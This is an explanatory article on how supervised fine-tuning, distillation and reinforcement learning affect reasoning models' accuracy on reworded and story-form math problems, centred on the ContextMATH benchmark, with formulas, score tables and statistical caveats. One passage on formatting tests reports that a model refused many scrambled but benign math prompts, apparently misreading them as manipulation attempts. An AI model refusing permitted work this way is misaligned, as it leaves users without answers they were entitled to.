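# How supervised fine-tuning and later training stages affect the robustness of reasoning models to reworded and contextual problems

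## The claim and the training stages it compares

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it in further rounds on mathematics, code and other problems whose answers a program can check. These models do very well on competition tests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Their scores fall when the same problems are reworded, and often fall a long way when a problem is presented as a story from which the solver must first extract the mathematics. Robustness here means how well a model keeps its accuracy when the wording changes. A round of training can raise a model's score on the standard test without improving its robustness as much.

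In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on ContextMATH, a benchmark they built by retelling problems from AIME and MATH-500 (a collection of easier competition problems) as realistic stories. They report that a first stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, "consistently improves both original and contextual accuracy" and narrows the gap between them. Further SFT, or reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, "does not improve contextual tasks". They suggest that later training over-specialises models to the standard format.

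Their example of a helpful first stage is a pair of models with seven billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made from it. On AIME 2024, accuracy on the original problems rose from 10.8% to 48.8%, and accuracy on the plainer of two story versions rose from 6.7% to 40.0%. As a share of the original score, the loss shrank from 38% to 18%. (On AIME 2025 the same pair went the other way, from 33% to 46%, though the base model solved so few of those problems that its percentage means little.)

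The reinforcement learning example is AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The claim is worded too strongly here, since accuracy on the same AIME 2024 stories rose from 40.0% to 48.8%. But the relative loss grew from 18% to 30%, because accuracy on the original problems rose faster. "Does not improve" can therefore be true of the relative loss but not of the accuracy. The more cautious wording in Cao and colleagues' appendix fits their figures better: a first supervised stage "tends to improve robustness", and additional tuning "often yields little benefit".

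The claim is a fairly minor part of the paper. Cao and colleagues do not mention it in the abstract published by the International Conference on Learning Representations, where the benchmark is called CORE-MATH, or list it among the key findings in their conference slides. The claim rests on a comparison of models that other groups had already released. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned some base models themselves to test whether training on stories helps, but they ran no reinforcement learning. Two released models can differ in their training problems, the source of their solutions and the length of their training, as well as in the training method, so a difference in robustness between them is not enough to identify the cause.

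### One problem in three forms

Cao and colleagues use Problem 15 of AIME 2025 to illustrate what a contextual problem requires. In the original, the solver counts the ordered triples of positive whole numbers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷, and reports the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. The count is 885,735, so the answer is 735.

In the Scenario Grounding (SG) version, the three numbers become the outputs of three components in a smart energy system. No output may exceed 729 units, and the outputs, each raised to the third power and added up, must total a multiple of 2,187. These two figures are 3⁶ and 3⁷. Every condition is still stated, and the solver only has to notice that the story describes a sum of cubes.

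Complexity Scaling (CS) also hides the conditions. In its version of the problem, three drones fly along separate axes, each for a whole number of steps that must stay below an unnamed power of 3. The solver learns only that 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not, so the limit must be 729, since 243 is too low and 2,187 is too high. An energy score, the sum of the cubed step counts, must be a multiple of another unnamed power of 3. A score of 1,458 fails and 8,748 passes. Since 1,458 is 2 × 3⁶ and 8,748 is 4 × 3⁷, the power must be 3⁷. These two small deductions return the solver to the original problem.

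The story differs slightly from the original problem, which allows a value of exactly 3⁶, whereas the drones' steps must remain "below" the threshold. A solver who takes "below" literally will exclude every triple that contains 729, which reduces the count to 873,422 and changes the answer to 422. A model could therefore follow the story's wording, do the mathematics correctly and still miss the expected answer of 735. One imprecise word in one item does not undermine a benchmark, but it shows how easily a retelling can change the problem, and why part of any measured drop in performance may come from the stories rather than the models.

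### Pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and distillation

In pre-training, a model processes an enormous body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is called the base model. It may have learned a great deal of mathematics, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions, so when given a problem it may produce a solution, another problem or a forum discussion.

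Supervised fine-tuning keeps this mechanism and changes the texts. Each example now consists of a problem $x$ and a worked solution $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the solution before token $t$. If the model gives the next token of the worked solution a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives the token a probability of 0.01, the loss grows by 4.6. The model thus gets a correction at every token, always towards the text in front of it. Whether the final answer is right does not enter into the formula, and a valid solution by another route earns no credit.

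Long worked solutions by human authors are scarce, so developers usually take them from a stronger model. In this process, called distillation, a "teacher" model supplies the training signal for a smaller "student". In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates the solutions and the student undergoes ordinary SFT on them. (A "policy" is a model seen as a rule for choosing the next token, and "off-policy" means that the texts come from a model other than the student.) DeepSeek released six models distilled this way from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, including the R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the example above. The "first stage of supervised fine-tuning" in that example therefore trained the student to imitate a much stronger model that had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its effect on robustness may be due as much to the teacher as to the method.

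In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution. At each token, the training procedure compares the student's probabilities with those the teacher would have assigned at the same point, then moves the student's towards the teacher's. The student therefore gets a signal about what to do after its own mistakes, such as misreading a condition in a story problem. The teacher's texts contain few examples of such mistakes, so a student trained only on them gets little practice in continuing from one.

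### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

The reinforcement learning discussed here requires only a known final answer to each problem, not a worked solution. The model attempts a problem, and a program gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, without grading the intermediate steps. AIME-style problems suit this method well because their answers are whole numbers, which are easy to check.

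Many of these models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeek's work on its DeepSeekMath model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

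One update runs as follows. The current model writes a group of $G$ attempts at a problem, and the checker gives each its reward $r_i$. Each attempt then receives an advantage, for which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

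If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt is given that attempt's advantage. The update therefore makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, even where a wrong attempt contains sound steps.

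A clipping rule keeps the change small. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct attempt once it has risen from 0.10 to 0.12. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then generates a new group of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The group average is a moving standard, which *DeepDiver* (2025) calls a "dynamic baseline". Once the model solves six attempts in eight, a correct attempt has an advantage of only +0.58 and a wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) deals with this by storing attempts with nonzero advantage and updating the model only when the store is full. The model therefore learns from problems it solves some of the time,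 and from whatever distinguishes its correct attempts from its wrong ones. If all the training problems are in standard notation, skill at reading a story never affects whether an attempt is correct, so the procedure cannot directly reward that skill.

Two models trained with reinforcement learning may differ in their training objectives as well as in the problems they were trained on. *OR Else* (2026), for example, describes Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO. Dr. GRPO's developers found that the original can favour longer and longer responses for reasons unrelated to correctness.

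### Three claims in one

With the stages laid out, the sentence from Cao and colleagues comes apart into three statements, any of which could be true without the others:

- A first stage of SFT raises accuracy on original and contextual problems and reduces the share of accuracy lost to the story.
- Reinforcement learning after that stage adds little on contextual problems.
- More SFT after that stage adds little on contextual problems.

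Each stage needs its own comparison, between a model and the one it was trained from. The starting model is clear for reinforcement learning, since NVIDIA's *AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B* page states that training was entirely by RL and started from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. It is less clear for further SFT. Cao and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which they treat as a descendant of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished reasoning model. But LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025) quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the model from Qwen3 8B Base, the version before any such tuning. On that account, the two models share a base and neither was trained from the other. DeepSeek's model is then an example of a first supervised stage, and comparing it with Qwen3-8B cannot show what a later supervised stage adds.

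A mistake about which model another was trained from matters so much because the claim combines the order of the stages with the kind of training. In its main examples, the first stage is supervised and the later one is reinforcement learning. A base model that solves a tenth of the problems has far more room to improve than a tuned model that solves half, so perhaps any competent first stage would bring a large gain. Reinforcement learning can also come first. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying it directly to a base model, without supervised training, and the full ContextMATH results include several smaller models of this "zero" type. If they gain robustness as the distilled models do, the gain comes from being the first stage. If they do not, the case for supervised training is stronger, although the teacher model's contribution would still need to be separated from the effect of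 supervised training itself.

When a model goes through several training stages, comparing it with its base model measures their combined effect. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B* (2025), for example, began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and went through SFT and then RL, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages. To compare the two kinds of training, an experimenter would train two copies of one base model on the same problems, one with worked solutions and the other with rewards. To test the effect of order, the experimenter would have to run the same two stages in both orders.

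## How robustness to rewording is tested and scored

To compare training stages, researchers score each model's robustness. The score depends on how they reword the problems and how they combine the model's accuracy on the original and reworded versions into one number. There is no standard for either choice, and the same further training can appear to make a model more or less robust depending on which methods they use.

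### From competition problem to story

Cao and colleagues started with the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 30 of AIME 2025 and the MATH-500 problems at difficulty level 3 or above, since they found easier problems less suitable for meaningful stories. They used o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, to write the drafts. For the Scenario Grounding (SG) version, they prompted it to first list every number, variable, shape and operation in the problem and pair each with a specific thing in the world. For example, an unknown x should become an initial number of barrels of oil, not just an "initial quantity". The model then had to turn the operations into rules of the story, so f(x) = 2x + 3 might become a machine that doubles its input and adds 3. Finally, it had to write a story that asked for the same value as the original problem and avoided mathematical terms and symbols. o1-mini then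 checked its draft for missing or changed conditions and revised it.

For the Complexity Scaling (CS) version, o1-mini is prompted to make the real-world version harder while keeping its mathematical core. Besides hidden conditions like those in the drone story, the prompt calls for plausible but irrelevant details, such as a drone's battery capacity, its wingspan or the colour of its packages, to increase "cognitive load and realism".

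A model can therefore fail a CS problem for reasons other than the wording. It may interpret the story correctly but make a mistake in one of the extra deductions, or it may use an irrelevant number. A person would probably find these problems harder too. The drop from the original to CS reflects both lost robustness and added difficulty, and the scores do not separate the two. SG comes closer to a pure test of rewording, but its stories still average 133 words (176 for CS), and removing the notation also removes its cues about the type of problem.

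Three experts, all with advanced degrees in computer science and backgrounds in competition mathematics, independently reviewed the stories. They turned each story back into an abstract problem and compared it with the original. They also gave the stories to Gemini and GPT-5 and, where these models failed, looked for an ambiguity that might explain the failure. This last check could flag faulty stories that Gemini or GPT-5 failed to solve, but not those that only other models failed to solve. It may therefore have slightly raised the scores of the Gemini and GPT-5 versions that Cao and colleagues later tested.

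Like the drone story with its imprecise "below", another flawed story passed the review. It describes two rectangular platforms beside a straight track. The first is 107 metres long and 16 wide, and the expected solution needs its 107-metre side to run from back to front. The second is 184 metres long and 17 wide, but the expected solution needs its 184-metre side to run from left to right. DeepSeek-R1 placed the second platform's 17-metre side from left to right, consistent with the first platform, which gives a distance of about 60.5 metres instead of the expected 104. Cao and colleagues present this as a typical misreading by the model, but the model's reading seems at least as natural as the intended one.

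The test covered 46 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 15 models that Cao and colleagues class as proprietary. Each open model made 16 attempts at every problem, and its score is the average over all of them. The proprietary models attempted only the AIME problems, and only once each because of cost and rate limits. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, but DeepSeek-R1 was limited to about 16,000 and Alibaba's QwQ-plus to about 8,000. A low limit can cut off a solution before the model reaches an answer, which may happen more often on the stories if they take longer to solve.

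### The overall drops

On average, open models lost 13 points on SG and 34 on CS, while proprietary models lost 13 on SG and 20 on CS. Cao and colleagues give these figures as points in their abstract but as percentages in their introduction. Points are consistent with their detailed results, in which the proprietary models average about 54% on the original AIME problems, 42% on SG and 34% on CS.

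The 34-point drop for open models compares accuracy on different sets of problems. The average for the original problems includes MATH-500, which has no CS version because some of its problems are too simple to disguise. Open models average about 76% on MATH-500 and 41% on AIME, so including MATH-500 makes the drop larger. When only AIME is counted, open models lose about 22 points on CS, and proprietary models lose 20. Because open models start lower, they lose more than half of their accuracy, while proprietary models lose a little over a third.

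Larger models usually keep more of their accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, the share of the original AIME 2024 score lost on CS falls from 73% at 1.7 billion parameters to 51% at 4 billion, 42% at 8 billion, 36% at 14 billion and 30% at 32 billion. The pattern is less regular in NVIDIA's OpenMath-Nemotron family, where the loss falls from 77% at 1.5 billion parameters to 59% at 7 billion and 43% at 14 billion, before rising to 51% at 32 billion.

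Large models still lose accuracy on the reworded problems. GPT-5, which had the best scores on the AIME stories, solved 27 of the 30 original AIME 2025 problems (90.0%), 24 of the SG versions (80.0%) and 20 of the CS versions (66.7%). Its accuracy fell less on AIME 2024, from 90.0% on the originals to 83.3% on the SG versions and 80.0% on the CS versions.

### What other tests change

OpenAI and its competitors have released several stronger models since GPT-5, and other robustness tests include some of them. But each test changes problems in a different way, so a small drop in score on one does not imply a small drop on another.

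The mildest change replaces one story with another. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) uses 130 competition problems at high-school level, each of which already had a real-world setting and an unknown. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash together produced four rewrites of each problem, changing the setting, wording and variable name but keeping the numbers, solution and answer. For example, two dog walkers with 16 and 12 dogs become two book collectors with 16 first editions and 12 signed copies. GPT-5's score fell only from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 0.2 points. The largest loss among the 34 models was 11.5 points, for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B.

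Two differences between the tests may explain why GPT-5 loses less than one point here but ten points on the AIME 2025 stories. AIME problems are harder, and ContextMATH often replaces notation with a story, whereas Kirtane and colleagues replace one story with another. A model that has learned to extract equations from stories about dogs should also be able to extract them from stories about books.

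*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrases of AIME 2026, mainly to find out whether models had seen the problems before. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reworded each problem while keeping its quantities, conditions and answer, and OpenAI's Codex checked the result. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem, and the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a loss of three. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both newer proprietary models, solved all 30 original problems, but the paper gives paraphrase results only for the two K2-Horizon models, so these perfect scores don't show whether the newer models are robust to rewording.

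Other tests also change the numbers, and therefore the answer, so that a model can't succeed by remembering the original answer. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of grade-school problems from GSM-Symbolic, a collection that varies names and numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. These problems are much easier than AIME, and changing the numbers can reveal few weaknesses in a model that makes so few errors on the originals.

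The most recent leading models with published losses were tested on changes to formatting. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 fixed transformations to the text of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Some reverse the letters in each word or the order of the sentences. Others alternate the letters of two problems, or write the text along the edge of a rectangle or in a zigzag through a grid. For all but the simplest transformation, the prompt explains how to undo the change. The model must first recover the original problem, whose wording is unchanged, and then solve it.

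Across the 13 transformations, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to manipulate the model. The open models also had large losses, but not because of refusals. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 lost 47%, and accuracy fell to zero on some transformations that split words into single letters. On the rectangle task, Nemotron wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem without solving any. Answers that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong, so some of these models may simply have run out of tokens.

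This is a demanding test of following a decoding procedure, which story problems don't require. The difficulty can depend on the exact format. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran through the grid in horizontal rows but 65% when it ran in vertical columns. The transformations closest to rewording swap words for their opposites or insert double negations, and all the models handled these relatively well. GPT-5.4's small loss is therefore good evidence that it can usually handle strange formatting, but only weak evidence about its accuracy on story problems.

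In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Frieday, Blank and colleagues (2026) propose a competition in which participants try to determine from a model's internal workings whether it solves problems robustly. The organisers plan to supply new olympiad-level problems in a symbolic form from which they can generate variants.

### Absolute and relative drops

Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on the original problems and $b$ on the reworded ones. The absolute drop is the difference in percentage points,

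$$D = a - b,$$

and the relative drop is that difference as a share of the original accuracy,

$$R = \frac{a-b}{a} = 1 - \frac{b}{a}.$$

Falls in accuracy from 80% to 60% and from 40% to 20% are both absolute drops of 20 points, but the relative drops are 25% and 50%. The absolute drop favours weak models, since a model that solves 5% of the original problems cannot lose more than 5 points. The relative drop corrects for this by dividing the loss by the model's accuracy on the original problems.

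Suppose a model interprets a story correctly with probability $q$. If it then solves the problem as often as it solves the original, and never gets the right answer from a wrong interpretation, then $b = qa$ and the relative drop is $1 - q$, the share of stories it misinterprets. Under these assumptions, training that improves only the model's mathematics raises $a$ and $b$ in proportion and leaves the relative drop unchanged.

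The two models that Cao and colleagues use as their reinforcement learning example show how far the measures can diverge. Each cell below gives the number for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first, then the number for AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B.

| Test | Original accuracy (%) | Story accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SG | 48.8 → 69.2 | 40.0 → 48.8 | 8.8 → 20.4 | 18 → 30 |
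| AIME 2024, CS | 48.8 → 69.2 | 23.3 → 32.9 | 25.5 → 36.3 | 52 → 52 |
| AIME 2025, SG | 41.7 → 54.2 | 22.5 → 26.7 | 19.2 → 27.5 | 46 → 51 |
| AIME 2025, CS | 41.7 → 54.2 | 15.0 → 22.5 | 26.7 → 31.7 | 64 → 58 |
| MATH-500, SG | 87.4 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 79.0 | 13.5 → 10.9 | 15 → 12 |

On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by 20.4 points on the original problems, but only by 8.8 on the SG stories and 9.6 on the CS stories. The model solved 48.8% of the SG stories and would have needed to solve about 57% to keep the relative drop at 18%. CS accuracy rose almost exactly in proportion to accuracy on the original problems, so the relative drop stayed at 52%, although the absolute drop grew by nearly 11 points.

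Story accuracy rises in all five rows. The relative drop grows on both sets of AIME SG stories, stays the same on the AIME 2024 CS problems, and shrinks on the AIME 2025 CS problems and on MATH-500.

Kirtane and colleagues tested the same two models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 73.1% on their original problems to 67.1% on the rewordings, and AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B fell from 79.2% to 77.1%. The first model lost 6.0 points, or about 8% of its original accuracy, and the second lost 2.1 points, or under 3%. On this milder test, the model after reinforcement learning is more robust by every measure.

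The relative drop can grow without the model becoming worse at interpreting stories. For example, a model might solve 15 of 30 original problems and 12 of these as stories, which is a relative drop of 20%. If further training lets it also solve 6 harder problems, 3 of them as stories, it now solves 21 originals and 15 stories. Its relative drop rises to 29%, although it still solves every story it solved before. Converted to counts out of 30, the scores in the first row of the table are about the same as these invented ones, both before and after reinforcement learning.

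If harder problems also make harder stories, the relative drop will tend to grow whenever a model starts to solve harder problems. Cao and colleagues favour another explanation, that training teaches habits that work only on the standard format. Average scores can't separate the two explanations because they mix problems the model could already solve with problems it learned to solve later. Cao and colleagues would need to compare the model's scores on the story versions of these two groups.

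Story accuracy matters most to someone who wants a model to solve practical problems, and AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B has the higher story accuracy on every ContextMATH set. The relative drop is useful for studying whether progress on standard problems carries over proportionally to stories.

### Noise from small tests

An AIME set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If the 30 problems are a sample of the many that the competition might have set, and a model makes one attempt at each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score $p$ is

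$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the value a much larger test would give. With $n = 30$, it is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 9.1 points. For a score of 90%, it is 5.5 points.

Each open model attempted every problem 16 times, which reduces this error, but only the part that comes from the model's own randomness. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, 16 attempts would cut the standard error from 9.1 points to 2.3. If it always solved 15 problems and never solved the other 15, the error would stay at 9.1 however many attempts it made. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of problems matters. It reports results for versions of Qwen3-4B on four years of AIME, with 16 samples per problem, and one version scored 15.2% on the 2022 problems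 and 23.1% on the 2024 problems.

A drop is less noisy than the two scores behind it suggest, because both scores come from the same problems. A problem that is too hard for a model lowers both of them and leaves the difference unchanged. Only problems that change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, affect the drop. Kutakh counts these directly. Of the thousand pairs he gave Claude Haiku 4.5, 18 "broke" (the model solved the original but not the variant) and 5 were "fixed" (the reverse). With $k$ broken and $f$ fixed problems among $n$, the standard error of the drop is

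$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{k + f - \frac{(k-f)^2}{n}}.$$

For the drop of 1.3 points, this gives an uncertainty of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 if the two scores came from unrelated sets of problems. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than 0.5 because the thousand pairs include several variants of the same original. Counting broken and fixed problems also helps detect instability that doesn't appear in the net drop, since a model with ten broken problems and ten fixed ones has a drop of zero.

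The same formula can be applied to GPT-5's results on AIME 2025, assuming that no new correct answers offset the ones it lost. GPT-5 solved 27 of the original problems and 24 of the SG versions. That is a drop of 10 points with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could plausibly account for much of it. On CS it solved seven fewer problems than on the originals, a drop of 23.3 points with a standard error of 7.7, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The paraphrases of AIME 2026 give weaker evidence than either comparison. K2-Horizon-375B lost one problem, which can happen when a model attempts the same wording twice. K2-Horizon-7B lost three, and if three results change at random, all three will change for the worse one time in eight.

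Averaging over many models does not remove this noise, because they all attempted the same problems and stories, so one misleading story can lower dozens of scores at once. To check how much the results depend on the particular stories, Cao and colleagues wrote two more SG versions of AIME 2024 and tested the proprietary models on them. For most models, the average over the three versions was close to the first result. GPT-5, for example, scored 83.3% on the first version and 82.2% on average. But GPT-4.1-mini scored 26.7% on the first version and 34.4% on average, which reduces its relative drop from 43% to 26%. The choice of story can therefore change a relative drop by more than the 12 points that separate R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B on the AIME 2024 stories.

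That difference therefore calls for some caution. In absolute terms, the SG drop on AIME 2024 is 11.6 points larger after reinforcement learning, or about three and a half problems. The change is in the same direction on the AIME 2025 stories, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is in the opposite direction on MATH-500, the largest of the three sets.

Relative drops become unreliable when the original score is near zero, because a small error in that score then changes the result substantially. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 5.0% of the original AIME 2025 problems and 3.3% of the SG versions, a relative drop of 33%. If its original score had been 4.0%, the drop would have been 17%, and at 6.0% it would have been 44%. Changing AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B's original AIME 2024 score by one point changes its relative drop by only about one percentage point.

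Very low scores can also make robustness results meaningless. Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the AIME 2025 SG stories but 0.4% of the CS stories, so it appears more robust on the harder version. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, went from 6.7% on the original AIME 2025 problems to 10.0% on SG. Cao and colleagues list this 50% gain as a 50% loss.

The Qwen2.5 base models all score below 12% on both AIME sets, so their relative drops there are the least reliable results. Most of the evidence about the first supervised stage uses these models as its starting point. Their drops on MATH-500 are more reliable because it has more problems and the models solve between a third and a half of them in their original form.

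## What the first stage of tuning does

The best evidence that a first supervised stage helps comes from models that Cao and colleagues tuned, because they tested each one before and after a single, known round of training. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 50,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult algebra, calculus and geometry problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Each model was trained to reproduce one solution per problem over 1,200 steps of 128 examples, or about three passes through the set. These runs used only problems in ordinary mathematical form, though Cao and colleagues also trained other models on stories.

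The table gives each model's accuracy before and after training. The "share kept" is story accuracy divided by original accuracy, which equals 100% minus the relative drop.

| Base model and test | Original (%) | SG (%) | CS (%) | Share kept on SG (%) | Share kept on CS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 9.8 → 32.5 | 6.2 → 27.3 | 3.3 → 14.2 | 63 → 84 | 34 → 44 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 → 44.4 | 7.5 → 35.4 | 2.9 → 20.0 | 56 → 80 | 22 → 45 |
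| 14B, AIME 2024 | 14.8 → 50.4 | 11.0 → 39.0 | 4.8 → 25.2 | 74 → 77 | 32 → 50 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 8.1 → 27.9 | 4.0 → 18.5 | 0.8 → 11.5 | 49 → 66 | 10 → 41 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 10.2 → 32.7 | 6.0 → 21.2 | 1.2 → 15.0 | 59 → 65 | 12 → 46 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.2 → 41.7 | 7.1 → 25.2 | 1.2 → 20.4 | 70 → 60 | 12 → 49 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 51.7 → 80.5 | 40.3 → 65.5 | – | 78 → 81 | – |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 58.5 → 85.7 | 46.2 → 74.0 | – | 79 → 86 | – |
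| 14B, MATH-500 | 60.8 → 85.9 | 50.2 → 73.4 | – | 83 → 85 | – |

Accuracy on the story problems rose in every case, although the models had not trained on any stories. Before training, the 14B model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 CS problems was about a third of its accuracy on the original problems. After training, it was half.

The share kept rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. It fell only for the 14B model on the AIME 2025 SG stories, from 70% to 60%, which could be due to chance. There would have been no fall if the base model had scored 6.1% on the stories instead of 7.1%, a difference of about five correct answers out of 480 (assuming 16 attempts per problem, as in the main test). The largest gains are also uncertain. On the AIME 2025 CS stories, the 14B base model was right in about 6 of 480 attempts, so its 12% share is very imprecise. On MATH-500, where the results are more reliable,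 the share kept rose by only 3 to 7 points.

The absolute drop, by contrast, grew in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For the 14B model on the AIME 2024 CS stories, it rose from 10.0 to 25.2 points. Since base models have little accuracy to lose, almost any successful first stage will increase the absolute drop. Cao and colleagues' claim that a first stage narrows the gap is therefore about the relative drop. If a growing absolute drop counts against later reinforcement learning, it must also count against the first supervised stage.

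A model may keep a larger share of its accuracy on CS without reading stories better, because a model that makes fewer mistakes in general will also get more of the hidden deductions right. Comparing CS accuracy with SG accuracy roughly separates the two effects. For the 14B model on AIME 2024, CS accuracy rose from 44% to 65% of SG accuracy, while SG accuracy rose only from 74% to 77% of accuracy on the original problems. If each CS story hid two conditions, the CS gain would fit a model that went from getting two-thirds of such deductions right to getting four-fifths right. For the 4B model, CS accuracy stayed at just over half of SG accuracy, and the whole improvement was in the share of original accuracy kept on SG.

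Cao and colleagues also tested these models on Math-Perturb, which contains two altered versions of the hardest MATH problems. Simple changes details such as the numbers, and Hard changes the underlying mathematics. Training raised the 14B model's score from 63.5% to 85.5% on Simple and from 43.9% to 75.0% on Hard. Its Hard score therefore went from 69% to 88% of its Simple score, and the two smaller models improved by similar amounts. Part of this narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since a model that solves 85% of the Simple problems has little room to improve on them. Even so, training on ordinary problems clearly taught these models more than how to repeat familiar solutions.

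### DeepSeek's distilled models and their bases

ContextMATH also includes four of DeepSeek's distilled models and the base models they were made from, at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In 17 of 20 comparisons, the distilled model had a smaller relative drop than its base model. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 11.7% of the original problems and 2.5% of the SG stories, a relative drop of 79%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was distilled from it, solved 28.3% and 20.0%, a drop of 29%. On the CS stories, the relative drop shrank from 96% to 75% for the 1.5B pair and from 85% to 52% for the 7B pair.

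Two exceptions are on the AIME 2025 SG stories. One is the 7B pair, already mentioned, and the other is the 32B pair, whose relative drop grew from 22% to 30%. Both base models' scores are too low to be reliable. These two exceptions and the one in the controlled runs are not independent, because all three involve the same 30 stories. In the remaining exception, the 1.5B pair's relative drop on MATH-500 grew only from 21% to 22%.

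A supervised first stage can also lower accuracy. Eurus-2-7B-SFT, another supervised fine-tune of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a different group, did worse than its base on AIME 2024, both on the original problems (6.7% against 10.8%) and on the SG stories (3.3% against 6.7%). On MATH-500 its accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the originals but only 1.8 on the stories, so its relative drop on the stories grew from 18% to 23%. Cao and colleagues say that a first supervised stage "consistently improves" accuracy on both originals and stories, but the AIME results, reported in their appendix, contradict this.

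NVIDIA's OpenMath-Nemotron-7B also comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It solved 72.9% of the original AIME 2024 problems, compared with 48.8% for DeepSeek's distilled model, but its score fell by a larger share on the SG stories (29% against 18%). On AIME 2025, its score fell by a smaller share (33% against 46%). The three supervised first stages on this base model therefore gave quite different results, and the training data probably matter as much as the method.

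### Reinforcement learning as the first stage

These gains might come from supervised training specifically, or any first round of tuning might produce them. The table below compares supervised models with some "zero" models from the same base, whose first round was reinforcement learning, to help distinguish between these explanations.

| Model | First stage | AIME 2024 original (%) | AIME 2024 CS, relative drop (%) | MATH-500 SG, relative drop (%) |
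|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 11.2 | 70 | 16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | 69.6 | 44 | 12 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 43.8 | 42 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none | 10.8 | 85 | 18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 48.8 | 52 | 15 |
| Eurus-2-7B-SFT | SFT | 6.7 | 50 | 23 |
| DeepMath-Zero-Math-7B | RL | 30.4 | 70 | 18 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero | RL | 20.0 | 67 | 34 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 32.5 | 91 | 33 |
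| SRL-Zero-7B | RL | 16.2 | 95 | 33 |

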